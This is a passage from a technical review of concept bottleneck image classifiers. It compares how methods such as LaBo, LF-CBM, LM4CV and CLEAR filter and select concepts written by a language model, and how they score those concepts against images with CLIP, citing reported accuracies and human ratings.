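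Such concepts remain in published concept sets even after filtering. For CUB, Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a loud, high-pitched song" in LF-CBM's set, alongside the rasping voice and the Mohs hardness. LaBo's set includes "song is a trill", "cawing can be quite loud and annoying" and "adds color and life to our forests". It also includes "named after anna mary robertson, better known as grandma moses", which GPT-3 presumably wrote about Anna's hummingbird. Training on photos would not reveal that the bird is actually named after Anna Masséna, a French duchess.

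VLG-CBM's concept set contains "a trackpad or mouse" and "a loud caw". Srivastava and colleagues write that VLG-CBM's object detector automatically filters out non-visual concepts, but "loud, rasping voice" is in both the VLG-CBM and LF-CBM sets. Presumably the detector drew a box around some part of the bird. Debole and colleagues give examples but no counts, so their list shows that the filters let such concepts through but not how often.

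### What people made of LaBo's concepts

Yang and colleagues asked people on Mechanical Turk to judge LaBo's concepts for 20 random classes in each of the 11 datasets (two datasets have fewer than 20 classes). Three people judged each of the five concepts with the highest weights in each class. They saw the concept with 12 images and selected the images that had a part or aspect it described. Ten of the images were for the test itself, and two were controls from other classes.

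The two main measures differ in how Yang and colleagues chose the ten images. Factuality uses images of the class that the concept is supposed to describe, while groundability uses the ten images with the highest CLIP scores for the phrase. Each measure is the share of the ten that people selected. Annotators could also mark a phrase as non-visual, nonsensical or containing unknown words, and Yang and colleagues counted the phrase as invalid if at least two of the three annotators agreed.

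The table gives averages over the 11 datasets for the full LaBo method and two variants. One variant replaces LaBo's selection step, which looks for varied concepts that separate the classes, with a random choice from GPT-3's phrases. The other keeps the selection step but starts training from random weights.

| Version of LaBo | Factuality | Groundability | Non-visual | Nonsensical | Unknown vocabulary |
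|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.0% | 14.1% | 4.8% | 8.0% | 10.2% |
| Random selection | 22.8% | 22.5% | 5.6% | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Random starting weights | 14.1% | 20.2% | 5.8% | 8.7% | 10.7% |

With the full method, a typical concept described about one in four photos of its class. Of the ten photos that CLIP ranked highest for a concept, people accepted between one and two as matches. Yang and colleagues describe the concepts as "largely coherent, factual, and groundable". The low rates of invalid phrases support "coherent", but the averages don't support the other two words. Some of the shortfall is harmless, because a true concept can be out of view in many photos of the class, but some of it arises because the concept describes a visible property of something else. On CIFAR-10, the top three concepts for the horse include "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which surely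 came from the truck, and those for the frog include "two short, sharp horns on its head".

The 4.8% figure for non-visual concepts probably underestimates the share of descriptive ones. The instructions gave "member of the genus lilium and the family liliaceae" as an example of unknown vocabulary, so taxonomic facts may have ended up in that category. Annotators also made the opposite error, marking "small and black" as non-visual because CIFAR's images are so small. Yang and colleagues discarded answers that selected a control image, unless every annotator had done so, which removed 18% of the answers. For a common property such as "brown", some of those answers may have been correct.

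LaBo's selection step scored 1.2 points higher than random selection on factuality but 8.4 points lower on groundability. Yang and colleagues report that on ImageNet, the full method did better than both variants on both measures. But random selection had higher groundability on nine of the other ten datasets, all except skin lesions. The gap was widest for human actions, where random selection scored 29.9% and LaBo scored 8.1%.

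Flowers had the lowest factuality of any dataset, at 11.5%, compared with 18.6% for random selection on the same dataset. Yang and colleagues call GPT-3's knowledge of flowers "largely non-visual". For the Barbeton daisy, the top three concepts are its family, the city it is named after and a scientific name that belongs to the dandelion. A selection step that looks for phrases associated with few classes may well favour such facts, because a scientific name is almost as specific as the class name.

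With all the training images, LaBo named 99.4% of the flowers correctly, its highest accuracy on any dataset, even though its flower concepts were the least factual. With one image per class, flowers were the only dataset on which LaBo did worse than the linear probe, with 82.1% against 88.1%. This fits the idea that descriptive concepts are a poor starting point when there is little data to correct them. CLIP itself could also explain the result, since its image features are unusually good for flowers, which leaves less to gain, and it is poor at matching flower photos to their names.

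### Why specific descriptions are hard to match

Yang and colleagues attribute the lower groundability to their selection step, which prefers concepts that separate the classes and cover different aspects of them. These concepts are more specific and harder for CLIP to recognise. Yang and colleagues suggest that phrases with several components may be part of the reason.

One of LaBo's top concepts for the horned lark, "black horn on each side of their head", combines a colour, a shape and a position. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) tested which kinds of attribute CLIP can tie to the right object in an image, and found that it does well with colour, less well with shape and material, and poorly with relative size and position. CLIP would therefore match this concept mainly on "black" and "head". The whole phrase gets a single score, so a strong match on colour can also make up for missing horns. The highest-scoring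 photos could then show any bird with a black head.

Specific concepts may score lower on groundability partly because they are rarer, which makes them harder to find by chance. If a third of the photos in a collection show something brown, ten random photos would score about 33% for "brown". In the set that Yang and colleagues used for tuning CUB, each species has ten photos out of 2,000. A concept that fits only one species would score 0.5% by chance, and CLIP would need to find almost every photo of that species to reach 100%. Yang and colleagues don't adjust for this.

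Choosing concepts involves a trade-off between those that are easy to recognise and those that distinguish one class from another. "Brown" is easy to recognise but fits dozens of bird species, while the horns would identify the lark if CLIP could detect them. Even when a phrase describes something visible, CLIP may not detect it reliably. Debole and colleagues used CLIP to label images for the 112 CUB attributes that people had chosen, and the labels agreed only weakly with the human annotations, with a precision of 53% and a recall of 58%.

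### What happens when non-visual concepts go

*Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether removing descriptive concepts improves a classifier, using LaBo on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions. The phrases GPT-3 wrote for the seven diagnoses included many that no image could show, such as "most common type of precancerous lesion in the united states".

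Their filter relies on the observation that a text without visual content should score about the same on every image. For a concept c and a set of images X, they define the visual activation score as

V(c) = standard deviation of CLIP's score for c over all images in X.

The images need no labels. LaBo's selection step then favours concepts with a high V(c), alongside its usual criteria. Phrases such as "considered to be low-risk" and "may not become apparent for years" ranked at the bottom. The top five included "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders", but also "nose, ears, lips, and hands", which close-ups of skin lesions rarely show.

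| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo | LaBo with the visual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 36.5% | 53.2% |
| 2 | 58.5% | 44.9% | 45.4% |
| 4 | 44.9% | 44.5% | 47.4% |
| 8 | 49.0% | 43.0% | 46.1% |
| 16 | 61.5% | 58.5% | 61.4% |
| all | 82.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

The visual score raised accuracy in every row, by 16.7 points with one image per class and by 0.2 points with all of them. This pattern is plausible because a final layer with thousands of labelled images can learn to ignore useless concepts. The size of the largest gain is less convincing. With the filter, accuracy was higher with one image per class than with eight, and the linear probe was less accurate with four images than with two. These swings suggest that the results depend heavily on which images the researchers drew. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so a classifier that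 always answered "mole" would be more accurate than any of those tested with 16 images or fewer.

Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment, computing V(c) from 10,000 ImageNet photos instead of the skin images. Average accuracy across the five settings with few training images was 52.8%, compared with 50.7% with the skin images and 45.5% without the filter. The benefit is thus fairly consistent across image sets, though it almost disappears with full training data.

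It is less clear that visibility is the cause. V(c) measures how much CLIP's score varies, and the score for a crow's voice can vary widely if it follows the bird's colour. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, LaBo misclassified a photo of a basal cell carcinoma. Without the filter, the most influential concept for the correct diagnosis was "early detection and treatment of skin lesions can help prevent skin cancer". With the filter, it was "surrounded by red, inflamed skin", and the model got the diagnosis right. But the third most influential concept now began "a type of skin cancer that typically appears as", followed by a description of the tumour. That is close to a textbook definition of the disease, and its score may depend on the words "a type of skin cancer" as much as on the description.

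*Automating high-quality concept banks* (Ahmad and Ivanov, 2024) found that measures using both images and text captured the link between concept and class better than measures using text alone. Text similarity alone would be a worse guide because a phrase like "member of the daisy family" is very close in meaning to the name of a daisy but does not describe a visible property.

A later comparison is consistent with Kim and colleagues' results with full data. He and colleagues built their concepts from common words and used unlabelled photos to remove the non-visual ones. With all training images, their method averaged 85.6% and LaBo 85.2%. With one image per class, LaBo led by 63.0% to 57.8%, despite its descriptive concepts. He and colleagues attribute this lead to GPT-3's knowledge of the classes. Their method changes both the source and the kind of concepts, so the comparison can't isolate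 the effect of visibility. It does show that a purely visual vocabulary doesn't guarantee better accuracy when data is scarce, the setting where Kim and colleagues found their largest gain.

### The case for descriptive concepts

One argument for keeping descriptive concepts is that context helps to recognise scenes and actions. A drummer is easier to identify from "sitting on a stool in front of a drum set" than from any property of the person. LaBo's results on UCF-101, a dataset of 101 human actions, are consistent with this. LaBo reached 78.8% accuracy with one training image per class, compared with 60.6% for the linear probe, though the two were almost level when trained on all images, at 90.1% and 90.7%.

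However, these figures don't separate the effect of context from that of everything else GPT-3 wrote. The one-image gain was even larger on CIFAR-10, a dataset of ordinary objects and animals, at 91.1% against 62.4%. The drum set is also visible, so the result may support concepts about surroundings and poses, but it gives little support to phrases such as "keep bow and arrows in safe and dry place when not in use", which is among the top three concepts for archery. Even a CBM that relies on visible surroundings, such as stumps and ponds, could fail when the background changes, as the ordinary network did in Koh and colleagues' test with birds.

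A second argument for including non-visual facts is that experts use them. Birdwatchers use song and location, and dermatologists ask patients whether a lesion hurts. One of LaBo's top concepts for dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, is "generally not painful", which a doctor would find useful. But the doctor learns this from the patient, while LaBo gets the value from CLIP, which has only the image, so the value is a guess.

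Location is the non-visual fact with the best support. *Improved Zero-Shot Classification by Adapting VLMs with Text Descriptions* (2024) compared language-model descriptions of appearance, habitat and geographic region for plants and animals. Geographic information could be just as effective as appearance, and the two complemented each other. Adding descriptions only when classifying didn't help, but further training the vision-language model on images paired with such descriptions improved accuracy by 4 to 5% on average for birds and flowers that were new to the model. This is a good reason to use descriptive text in training, but a weaker reason to put "breeds in greenland" into an explanation, because the model still has to infer the region from the photo. A CBM could instead take location from the camera or pain from a questionnaire, which would give these concepts values that a person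 could check and correct. LaBo, LF-CBM, LM4CV and VLG-CBM don't have such inputs.

Tapli and colleagues make a third argument, that methods which take their concepts from images can't capture contextual cues or abstract and relational concepts, which they say are often critical for high-level understanding. They don't test this claim, and the results of He and colleagues count against it to some extent. With all training images, He and colleagues' visual vocabulary did slightly better than LaBo's concepts on satellite scenes (92.6% against 91.1%) and on CUB (83.0% against 81.9%). But their ten datasets don't include UCF-101 or any other set of human actions, where relations between people and objects should matter most.

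## Filtering and selecting the concept set

A language model's raw list of concepts contains non-visual phrases and is also long and repetitive. Filters shorten the list by deleting concepts that fail a test, whereas selection methods choose a set of a given size whose members classify well together. LF-CBM uses only filters, while LaBo and LM4CV depend mainly on selection.

### LF-CBM's five filters

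Oikarinen and colleagues run five filters in a fixed order. The second and third compare texts with one another, using cosine similarities from CLIP's text encoder and a sentence encoder trained only on text. The table shows how the filters affect a new set of 177 GPT-3 concepts for CIFAR-10, which has six animal classes and four vehicle classes.

| Filter | Deletes a concept if | Deleted for CIFAR-10 | Concepts left |
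|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Length | it has more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" and two others | 174 |
| 2. Class names | its similarity to any class name is above 0.85 | "a car", "cars", "vehicle", "animal", "truck driver" and five others | 164 |
| 3. Duplicates | its similarity to a concept already in the set is above 0.9 | "a street" (because of "a road"), "the ocean" (because of "the sea") and eight others | 154 |
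| 4. CLIP response | its five highest CLIP scores on the training images average less than a cut-off | "legs", "long legs", "passengers", "a mechanic" and three others | 147 |
| 5. Projection | the trained concept layer reproduces CLIP's scores too poorly (below 0.45) | "a bed", "a coffee mug", "a crew", "a house", "a wheel" | 142 |

Only the fourth filter's threshold differs between datasets. It is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365. CLIP's scores are lower on CIFAR's small images, and a larger dataset is more likely to contain five photos that match a concept well.

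The fifth filter runs after the concept layer has been trained. It compares the layer's scores for a concept with CLIP's scores on validation images, giving most weight to the images with the highest scores, and removes the concept if their agreement is below 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement. Oikarinen and colleagues set this limit by hand and found most of the other thresholds by trial and error, looking for the most useful explanations.

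Some of the deletions are mistakes. The length filter removed the phrase about white spots on the fur, which are easy to see, only because of the remark in brackets. The third filter removed both "a large, muscular body" and "a large boxy body" as duplicates of "a large body", although the first suits a horse and the second a truck. The fourth is meant to remove concepts that the images don't show, but CIFAR-10 has thousands of photos of horses, deer and dogs, and most of them show the animals' legs. A weak response from CLIP can mean that a property is absent or that CLIP is bad at detecting it, and the filter removes the concept in either case.

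### What the filters do to accuracy and explanations

Oikarinen and colleagues expected the filters to reduce accuracy slightly, because a larger concept set gives the final layer more inputs. On CIFAR-10, the model reached 86.26% with all five filters and 86.56% with none. When they removed the filters one at a time, removing the class-name filter raised accuracy the most, to 86.74%. This gain is small, but it exceeds the standard deviation between training runs of their main CIFAR-10 model (0.06 points), and it is consistent with CLIP's ability to recognise classes by name.

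On ImageNet, the filters cut the set from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. The duplicate filter reduced the set most, and 6,515 concepts remained without it. Accuracy stayed between 71.88% and 71.93% when any other single filter was off. Without the duplicate filter, accuracy fell to 70.90% and the final layer kept more non-zero weights than intended. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that their optimiser performs poorly with so many concepts. With no filters, training needed more memory than they had.

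Filtering changed the explanations far more than the accuracy, which differed by only 0.3 points. In the unfiltered CIFAR-10 model, the three largest weights for "automobile" belong to "cars", "car" and "a car", which restate the label without giving a reason for it. The concept of a bed also has a small positive weight, although no CIFAR-10 class depicts beds. In the filtered model, the largest weights belong to four wheels and a steering wheel, so a reader would trust the two models very differently.

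These filters are still in use. Shi and colleagues applied them in 2026 to five separately generated concept sets for CIFAR-100, and the average number of concepts per class fell from 26.4 to 17.5.

### LaBo's selection rule

LF-CBM keeps every concept that passes its tests, so the size of the set depends on how much the language model wrote. LaBo fixes the size in advance. After removing class names, Yang and colleagues choose 50 concepts for each class from the phrases that GPT-3 wrote for it. They look for the set C with the highest value of

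F(C) = α · Σ D(c) + β · Σ max φ(s, c).

The first sum runs over the chosen concepts c and rewards those that separate the classes (discriminability). The second sum runs over all the phrases s for the class and rewards a chosen set that represents them well (coverage). α and β set the balance between the two.

Discriminability starts from Sim(y, c), the average CLIP score of concept c on the training photos of class y. Dividing by the sum over all classes turns these averages into shares,

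p(y | c) = Sim(y, c) / Σ Sim(y′, c),

and D(c) is the negative entropy of the shares:

D(c) = Σ p(y | c) · log p(y | c).

It reaches its maximum of 0 when one class has the entire share, and its minimum when all classes have equal shares. The next table shows the calculation for two concepts and the three albatross classes in CUB, using invented CLIP scores and natural logarithms.

| Concept | Laysan | Black-footed | Sooty | Shares | D(c) |
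|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hooked bill | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | −1.099 |
| white underparts | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.429, 0.286, 0.286 | −1.079 |

The white underparts rank first, as they should, but only by 0.02. If the shares matched a birdwatcher's judgement more closely, at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, D would be −0.639. CLIP's scores tend to fall in a narrow range even when a concept clearly fits one class and not another, so the values of D are close together. This is presumably why α is typically tuned to ten million, while β is between 0 and 15.

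D(c) also doesn't depend on which class the concept came from. Suppose GPT-3 wrongly listed "sooty-brown plumage" for the Laysan albatross, and CLIP matched that phrase mainly to photos of the sooty albatross. The phrase would have a high D and could take one of the Laysan's 50 places. The final layer would then have to learn from the photos that the concept belongs to another bird.

For coverage, φ(s, c) is the cosine similarity between the CLIP vectors of texts s and c. The coverage score adds up each phrase's similarity to the closest concept in the chosen set. Suppose GPT-3 wrote "white head", "white head and neck" and "hooked bill" for a bird. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.5 to the third. Choosing both descriptions of the head gives 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. Choosing "white head" and "hooked bill" gives 1 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.9, so the more varied pair scores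 higher.

Trying every possible set of 50 would take far too long, so LaBo adds one concept at a time, always the one that raises F the most. Coverage has diminishing returns, since a second phrase about the head adds less than the first. Functions with this property are called submodular, and greedy search comes provably close to the best possible set for them.

### How much LaBo's selection matters

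Yang and colleagues compared their rule with four simpler ones. Each figure is an average over 11 datasets, with 50 concepts per class.

| How LaBo chooses the concepts | 1 image per class | 4 images | 16 images | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.24% | 70.42% | 78.29% | 85.06% |
| Highest CLIP score on photos of the class | 54.59% | 67.17% | 77.32% | 84.88% |
| Coverage only | 59.73% | 70.82% | 78.90% | 85.60% |
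| Discriminability only | 60.99% | 70.93% | 77.90% | 85.31% |
| Both terms | 63.03% | 71.88% | 79.10% | 85.71% |

The full rule beats random choice by 3.8 points with one image per class, but by only 0.65 points with all the images. In every column, choosing the phrases that best match photos of the class does worse than choosing at random. Such phrases probably resemble one another and also fit similar classes, as "hooked bill" fits the albatrosses.

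The number of concepts matters more than how they are chosen. With all the training images, LaBo's accuracy averaged 78.95% with one concept per class, 83.83% with five, 84.66% with ten and 85.71% with 50. Most of the gain therefore came from the first five concepts, and using five instead of 50 lowered accuracy by about two points. With one training image per class, increasing the number of concepts per class from one to 50 raised average accuracy from 41.89% to 63.03%.

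LaBo's main comparison is with the linear probe, again averaged over the 11 datasets. (The one-image result differs slightly from the 63.03% above because it comes from a separate experiment.)

| Training images per class | Linear probe | LaBo |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.69% | 63.35% |
| 2 | 65.13% | 68.10% |
| 4 | 72.33% | 72.08% |
| 8 | 77.38% | 76.19% |
| 16 | 81.53% | 79.11% |
| All | 87.38% | 85.72% |

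LaBo is more accurate than the probe only when trained on one or two images per class. When trained on all the images, it is less accurate on every dataset except ImageNet, where the two are nearly equal (83.97% for LaBo and 83.90% for the probe). The largest gap is on a dataset of textures, where LaBo reaches 77.30% and the probe reaches 81.68%.

Selection is not the largest of the several sources of LaBo's advantage with one image. With randomly chosen concepts, LaBo still beats the probe by 7.5 points. Much of that lead comes from the starting weights, which are based on GPT-3's pairing of concepts with classes and let the model make sensible predictions before any training. Yang and colleagues found that replacing these weights with random ones did the most harm when training images were scarce.

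The softmax function, which makes each class's weights positive and sum to one, matters at least as much. Without it, accuracy with one image per class fell from 63.03% to 52.66%, barely above the probe. With all images, it fell from 85.71% to 81.32%, a drop nearly seven times as large as that from random selection.

The probe is also a weak baseline when there is only one image per class. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) report in *Concepts from Representations* that the same version of CLIP averages 69.69% accuracy on these 11 datasets without any training images, by matching photos to class names. LaBo needs four images per class to exceed that. A CBM can't use the class names, but the comparison shows that LaBo's lead over the probe comes more from knowledge already in GPT-3 and CLIP than from the use of concepts.

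### LM4CV's search for a small set

Fifty concepts for each of CUB's 200 bird species make 10,000 concepts, too many for anyone to read through. In large sets, random words also do almost as well as GPT-3's concepts, so Yan and colleagues designed LM4CV to find a small set that all classes share. A small set can still be enough to distinguish 200 species, since even 32 yes-or-no answers allow more than four billion combinations, and concept scores carry more detail than a yes or no.

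LM4CV doesn't compare sets of phrases directly. It first finds out which vectors would be most useful, then looks for phrases close to them:

1. It creates K vectors of the same length as CLIP's text vectors. They start without any meaning in words.
2. It uses their similarities to each photo as provisional concept scores and trains a linear classifier on those scores. The vectors change along with the classifier's weights, so they move to wherever they separate the classes best.
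3. It takes the first vector and finds the GPT-3 concept with the highest cosine similarity to it. It does the same for each of the other vectors, skipping concepts it has already used.
4. It discards the learned vectors and trains the final layer on the scores of the real concepts.

The weak point is the third step. A vector that separates the classes well may lie far from any phrase, and its nearest neighbour may then do a different job. To prevent this, LM4CV adds a penalty to the classification loss L:

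L + λ · Σ √((Eⱼ − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (Eⱼ − μ)).

Here Eⱼ is the j-th learned vector, μ is the mean of the concepts' text vectors and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance relative to that variation. If the text vectors have a standard deviation of 0.1 along one axis and 0.02 along another, and the axes are uncorrelated, a deviation of 0.2 from the mean is 2 standard deviations on the first axis and 10 on the second. The penalty keeps the learned vectors within the region that real phrases occupy.

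With 32 concepts, LM4CV classified 60.27% of the CUB photos correctly. Yan and colleagues also applied several other selection methods to the same pool. Random choice reached 40.58%, and taking one concept from each of 32 clusters of similar texts reached 32.76%. Varied texts aren't enough, since they may vary in ways that don't distinguish the species. Taking the concepts with the highest average score over all photos reached only 18.00%, probably because a phrase that fits nearly every bird doesn't help separate one species from another.

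The penalty helps only for the larger of these small sets. With 32 concepts, removing it lowered accuracy by more than four points, to 55.88%. With 8 or 16 concepts, the search did slightly better without it. This may be because, with only eight vectors, each has to encode so much information that keeping it near real phrases hurts more than it helps.

Many of the 32 chosen bird concepts overlap. Six mention a white throat, including "distinctive white throat" and "distinctive white throat patch". The search can't use the same phrase twice, but unlike LF-CBM and LaBo, it has no rule against near-duplicates. Two learned vectors may have captured different features of the photos but ended up with almost the same words. Readers can't tell what the near-duplicate concept adds.

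LM4CV was also more accurate than LaBo when both used the same number of concepts. With 200 concepts for CUB, or one per species, LM4CV reached 63.88% and LaBo 60.93%. With 102 concepts for the 102 flower classes, LM4CV reached 87.26% and LaBo 80.98%. LaBo has to give every class its own concepts, while LM4CV can use all of its concepts for whatever separates the classes.

### Later selection methods

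*Conceptual Learning via Embedding Approximations for Reinforcing Interpretability and Transparency* (Dikter, Blau and Baskin, 2024) introduces CLEAR, a method that changes two parts of this search. LM4CV summarises the text vectors by their mean and covariance, which treats them as a single cluster. CLEAR instead trains a small neural network to estimate, for any point, the direction in which image and text vectors become denser. During training, it repeatedly moves copies of the learned vectors slightly in that direction, adding some random noise, and penalises the distance between each vector and its moved copy.

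CLEAR also assigns phrases to all the vectors at once. Suppose vector 1 has a similarity of 0.90 to phrase A and 0.85 to phrase B, while vector 2 has 0.88 to A and 0.60 to B. A one-by-one search gives A to vector 1 and leaves B for vector 2, for a total of 1.50. Swapping the phrases raises the total to 1.73. CLEAR finds the pairing with the highest total using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems.

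With 32 concepts on CUB, CLEAR reached 65.42%, five points more than LM4CV, and with 200 concepts it reached 70.18%. But Dikter and colleagues also used LaBo's much larger pool of phrases, and their own test on flowers suggests that this explains most of the improvement. With 32 concepts from a pool of 5,100 phrases, CLEAR classified 87.25% of the flowers correctly. With LM4CV's pool of 503 phrases it reached 80.09%, slightly less than LM4CV's own 80.88%. The new assignment step made little difference. Matching each vector to its nearest phrase instead gave 87.15%, and the gap stayed below one point at every size they tried. A bigger pool therefore seems to help more than a better search method, since a search can only find a good phrase if the language model wrote one.

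Arranging classes in a tree allows different concepts for different decisions. In Concept Flow Models, Wang and Paschke group similar classes by their CLIP image vectors and select a separate concept set for each branching point. At each point they fit a classifier with a penalty on the absolute size of its weights, which pushes most of them to zero, and keep the concepts with the highest total absolute weight. Each class then depends only on the concepts along its own path, so "doors" might help separate vehicles from animals without influencing the choice between a cat and a dog. This structure matched the accuracy of an ordinary CBM with the same total number of concepts.

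LaBo, LM4CV and CLEAR all need labelled photos to choose their concepts. Gong and colleagues do without labels by asking how well the text vectors can rebuild the image vectors. They look for the set C that minimises

Σᵢ ‖ Iᵢ − Σ βᵢ(c) · t(c) ‖²,

where Iᵢ is the vector of image i, t(c) is the text vector of concept c in C, and the βᵢ(c) are whatever numbers give the best fit for that image. Starting with an empty set, their algorithm adds the concept that reduces the error most. It skips any concept whose vector is an exact mixture of those already chosen, because such a concept adds no information.

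This rule can select at most 768 concepts, because CLIP's vectors have 768 numbers in the version that Gong and colleagues use, and no more than 768 such vectors can be independent. Any 768 texts with independent vectors can rebuild every image's vector perfectly, whatever the words mean, so the error is a useful guide only for sets well below that size.

Their full method averaged 86.97% on LaBo's 11 datasets, compared with 85.72% for LaBo and 87.38% for the probe. It also changed where the concepts come from and how the model scores them, so how much of the gain over LaBo came from the selection rule is unknown.

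All these methods require someone to choose the number of concepts. *AnyBottle* (2026) instead determines the number from the task. It compares the CBM with an existing, more opaque classifier, adds concepts that account for the remaining difference, and stops when the selection no longer changes. Its candidates are features that a neural network extracted from images, not phrases from a language model, but the stopping rule could also be useful for phrases.

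### What selection changes

The benefit of careful selection over random choice depends on how many concepts the model may use. The CUB and CIFAR-100 results below come from LM4CV, and the flower results come from CLEAR. All of them use the full training data.

| Dataset | Number of concepts | Random choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 8 | 7.02% | 31.67% |
| CUB | 32 | 40.58% | 60.27% |
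| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 64.34% | 66.30% |
| Flower-102 | 8 | 20.19% | 59.60% |
| Flower-102 | 32 | 70.19% | 87.25% |
| Flower-102 | 204 | 88.52% | 90.98% |

On flowers, the gain from selection falls from 39 points with eight concepts to 2.5 points with 204. LaBo's selection adds even less when it keeps 50 concepts per class. CIFAR-100 gains little at 32 concepts, presumably because its classes are so varied, from trees to tanks, that almost any 32 phrases cover many of the differences between them. Selection affects accuracy mainly when the set is very small or, as LaBo's one-image results show, when training images are scarce.

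Published accuracies for CUB can hide this, because the methods differ in their image networks as well as their concepts.

| Method | Concepts for CUB | Image network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM4CV | 32 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 60.3% |
| CLEAR | 200 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 70.2% |
| LF-CBM | 211 | ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 74.3% |
| LM4CV | 32 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% |
| LaBo | 10,000 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 81.9% |
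| LM4CV | 32 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | 82.6% |

Switching from the smallest CLIP model in the table to the largest raises LM4CV's accuracy by 22 points with the same number of concepts. When both methods use the CLIP model ViT-L/14, LaBo with 10,000 concepts is only seven points more accurate than LM4CV with 32. More concepts can also lower accuracy, as Dikter and colleagues found on CUB, where 64 concepts did better than the full pool of 10,000. The full pool is unlikely to contain less information, so the cause is probably how the final layer trains on so many overlapping scores.

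A smaller set reliably makes the model easier to inspect. LM4CV's final layer for CUB has 32 × 200 = 6,400 weights, while LaBo's has two million. LF-CBM keeps thousands of concepts but shortens explanations by penalising the weights until each class has only 25 to 35 nonzero ones. This second round of selection lowers accuracy more than the filters do. Oikarinen and colleagues report that removing the penalty raised accuracy from 71.95% to 74.09% on ImageNet and from 43.68% to 48.25% on Places365. But the explanations became almost useless. For a photo of a toy poodle, the ten largest contributions included "a ram" and "a marshmallow", and nearly all of the total came from the other 4,512 concepts.

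Shortening a concept list doesn't necessarily make it good. Yan and colleagues showed people pairs of four-concept sets for CIFAR-10, one from LM4CV and one random, and asked which was more useful for telling the ten classes apart. People chose LM4CV's set in 31.6% of votes and the random set in 19.0%, and the other 49.4% were ties. According to the human ratings, LaBo's selection made its concepts harder to match to photos. Both methods select concepts for classification, and neither includes a term for whether people understand the phrases or agree with CLIP's scores.

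Two equally accurate sets can also give different explanations. When Oikarinen and colleagues ran GPT-3 again for ImageNet and repeated the filtering, accuracy was 71.89%, compared with an average of 71.95% for the original set. *Concepts in Motion* (2025) similarly found only moderate differences in accuracy between five GPT-5 concept sets for classifying videos. But in the ImageNet example, the concepts and weights behind individual predictions changed considerably. For one photo, "wipes" and "toiletries" were important in both models, but their contributions differed. The reasons given for a prediction therefore depend partly on which concept set the language model generated.

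## Matching concepts to images

LaBo's concepts for the horned lark include "black horn on each side of their head", which describes a visible feature that few other birds have. This concept helps only if the model scores it high on photos that show the horns and low on photos that don't. A concept like "loud, rasping voice" can't be scored correctly from any photo. Both problems make the explanation misleading, but a bad concept needs to be rewritten or deleted, while a good concept that the model detects badly needs a better detector.

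Researchers have tried four main ways of producing each concept's score for an image: CLIP's similarity, a layer trained to imitate that similarity, an object detector, and a generative model that answers questions about the image or describes it.

### CLIP's similarity as the score

In LaBo, Yang and colleagues pass CLIP's similarities to the final layer without training anything in between. A new phrase therefore works immediately, but CLIP has to run on every new photo.

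A CLIP similarity score of 0.25 may be high for one phrase and low for another, so a reader can't tell from the score alone whether the concept is present. To turn the scores into yes-or-no answers, Debole and colleagues had to fit a separate threshold for each concept using human labels. Even with these thresholds, they found weak agreement between CLIP and the human labels on CUB.

CLIP can also detect the right property in the wrong part of an image. In computer-rendered scenes of an object in a coloured room, Debole and colleagues found that the score for "green object" also depended on whether the floor and walls were green or lime. *Grad-ECLIP* found that CLIP usually matches colours to the right object, but rendered scenes look little like the web photos CLIP learned from.

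CLIP scores each phrase separately, so the same bird can score highly for both "white belly" and "black belly". Zhong, Zou and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual training loss for ignoring that such concepts are mutually exclusive, and attribute other errors to biases from CLIP's pre-training (*Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*).

### A layer trained to follow CLIP

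LF-CBM uses CLIP only during training. Oikarinen and colleagues start with an existing image network, a concept set and training photos without concept labels. They compute CLIP's similarity between every photo and every concept, then train a matrix W that turns the network's features f(x) into one score per concept, W f(x).

For each concept, training compares two lists of numbers, CLIP's scores p and the layer's scores q on the same photos. Both lists are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The similarity to maximise is

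sim(p, q) = (p³ · q³) / (‖p³‖ ‖q³‖),

where p³ is the list with every entry cubed. This is an ordinary cosine apart from the cubes, which give extreme scores much more influence. Suppose one photo scores three standard deviations above the mean in both lists and another scores one. Without cubing, they would add 9 and 1 to the top of the fraction. With cubing, they add 729 and 1. The layer therefore has to agree with CLIP mainly on the clearest examples, which suits a concept like "flippers" that most photos don't show. Unusually low scores count just as heavily, since a cube keeps its sign.

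Training took between a few minutes and 20 hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the dataset. The table compares LF-CBM with the original network and with a version of that network whose final layer is equally sparse, with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class.

| Dataset | Concepts | Original network | Original network, sparse final layer | LF-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 88.80% | 82.96% | 86.40% |
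| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 70.10% | 58.34% | 65.13% |
| CUB | 211 | 76.70% | 75.96% | 74.31% |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 48.56% | 38.46% | 43.68% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 76.13% | 74.35% | 71.95% |

LF-CBM is less accurate than the original network on every dataset, but more accurate than a sparse version of that network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Places365. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so the scores add no information. But each score can combine all the features, so limiting the classifier to 30 concept weights restricts it less than limiting it to 30 feature weights. This seems to matter most when the network was trained on other data. The sparse network is more accurate on CUB and ImageNet, where Oikarinen and colleagues used networks trained on those same datasets, with features that already separate the classes.

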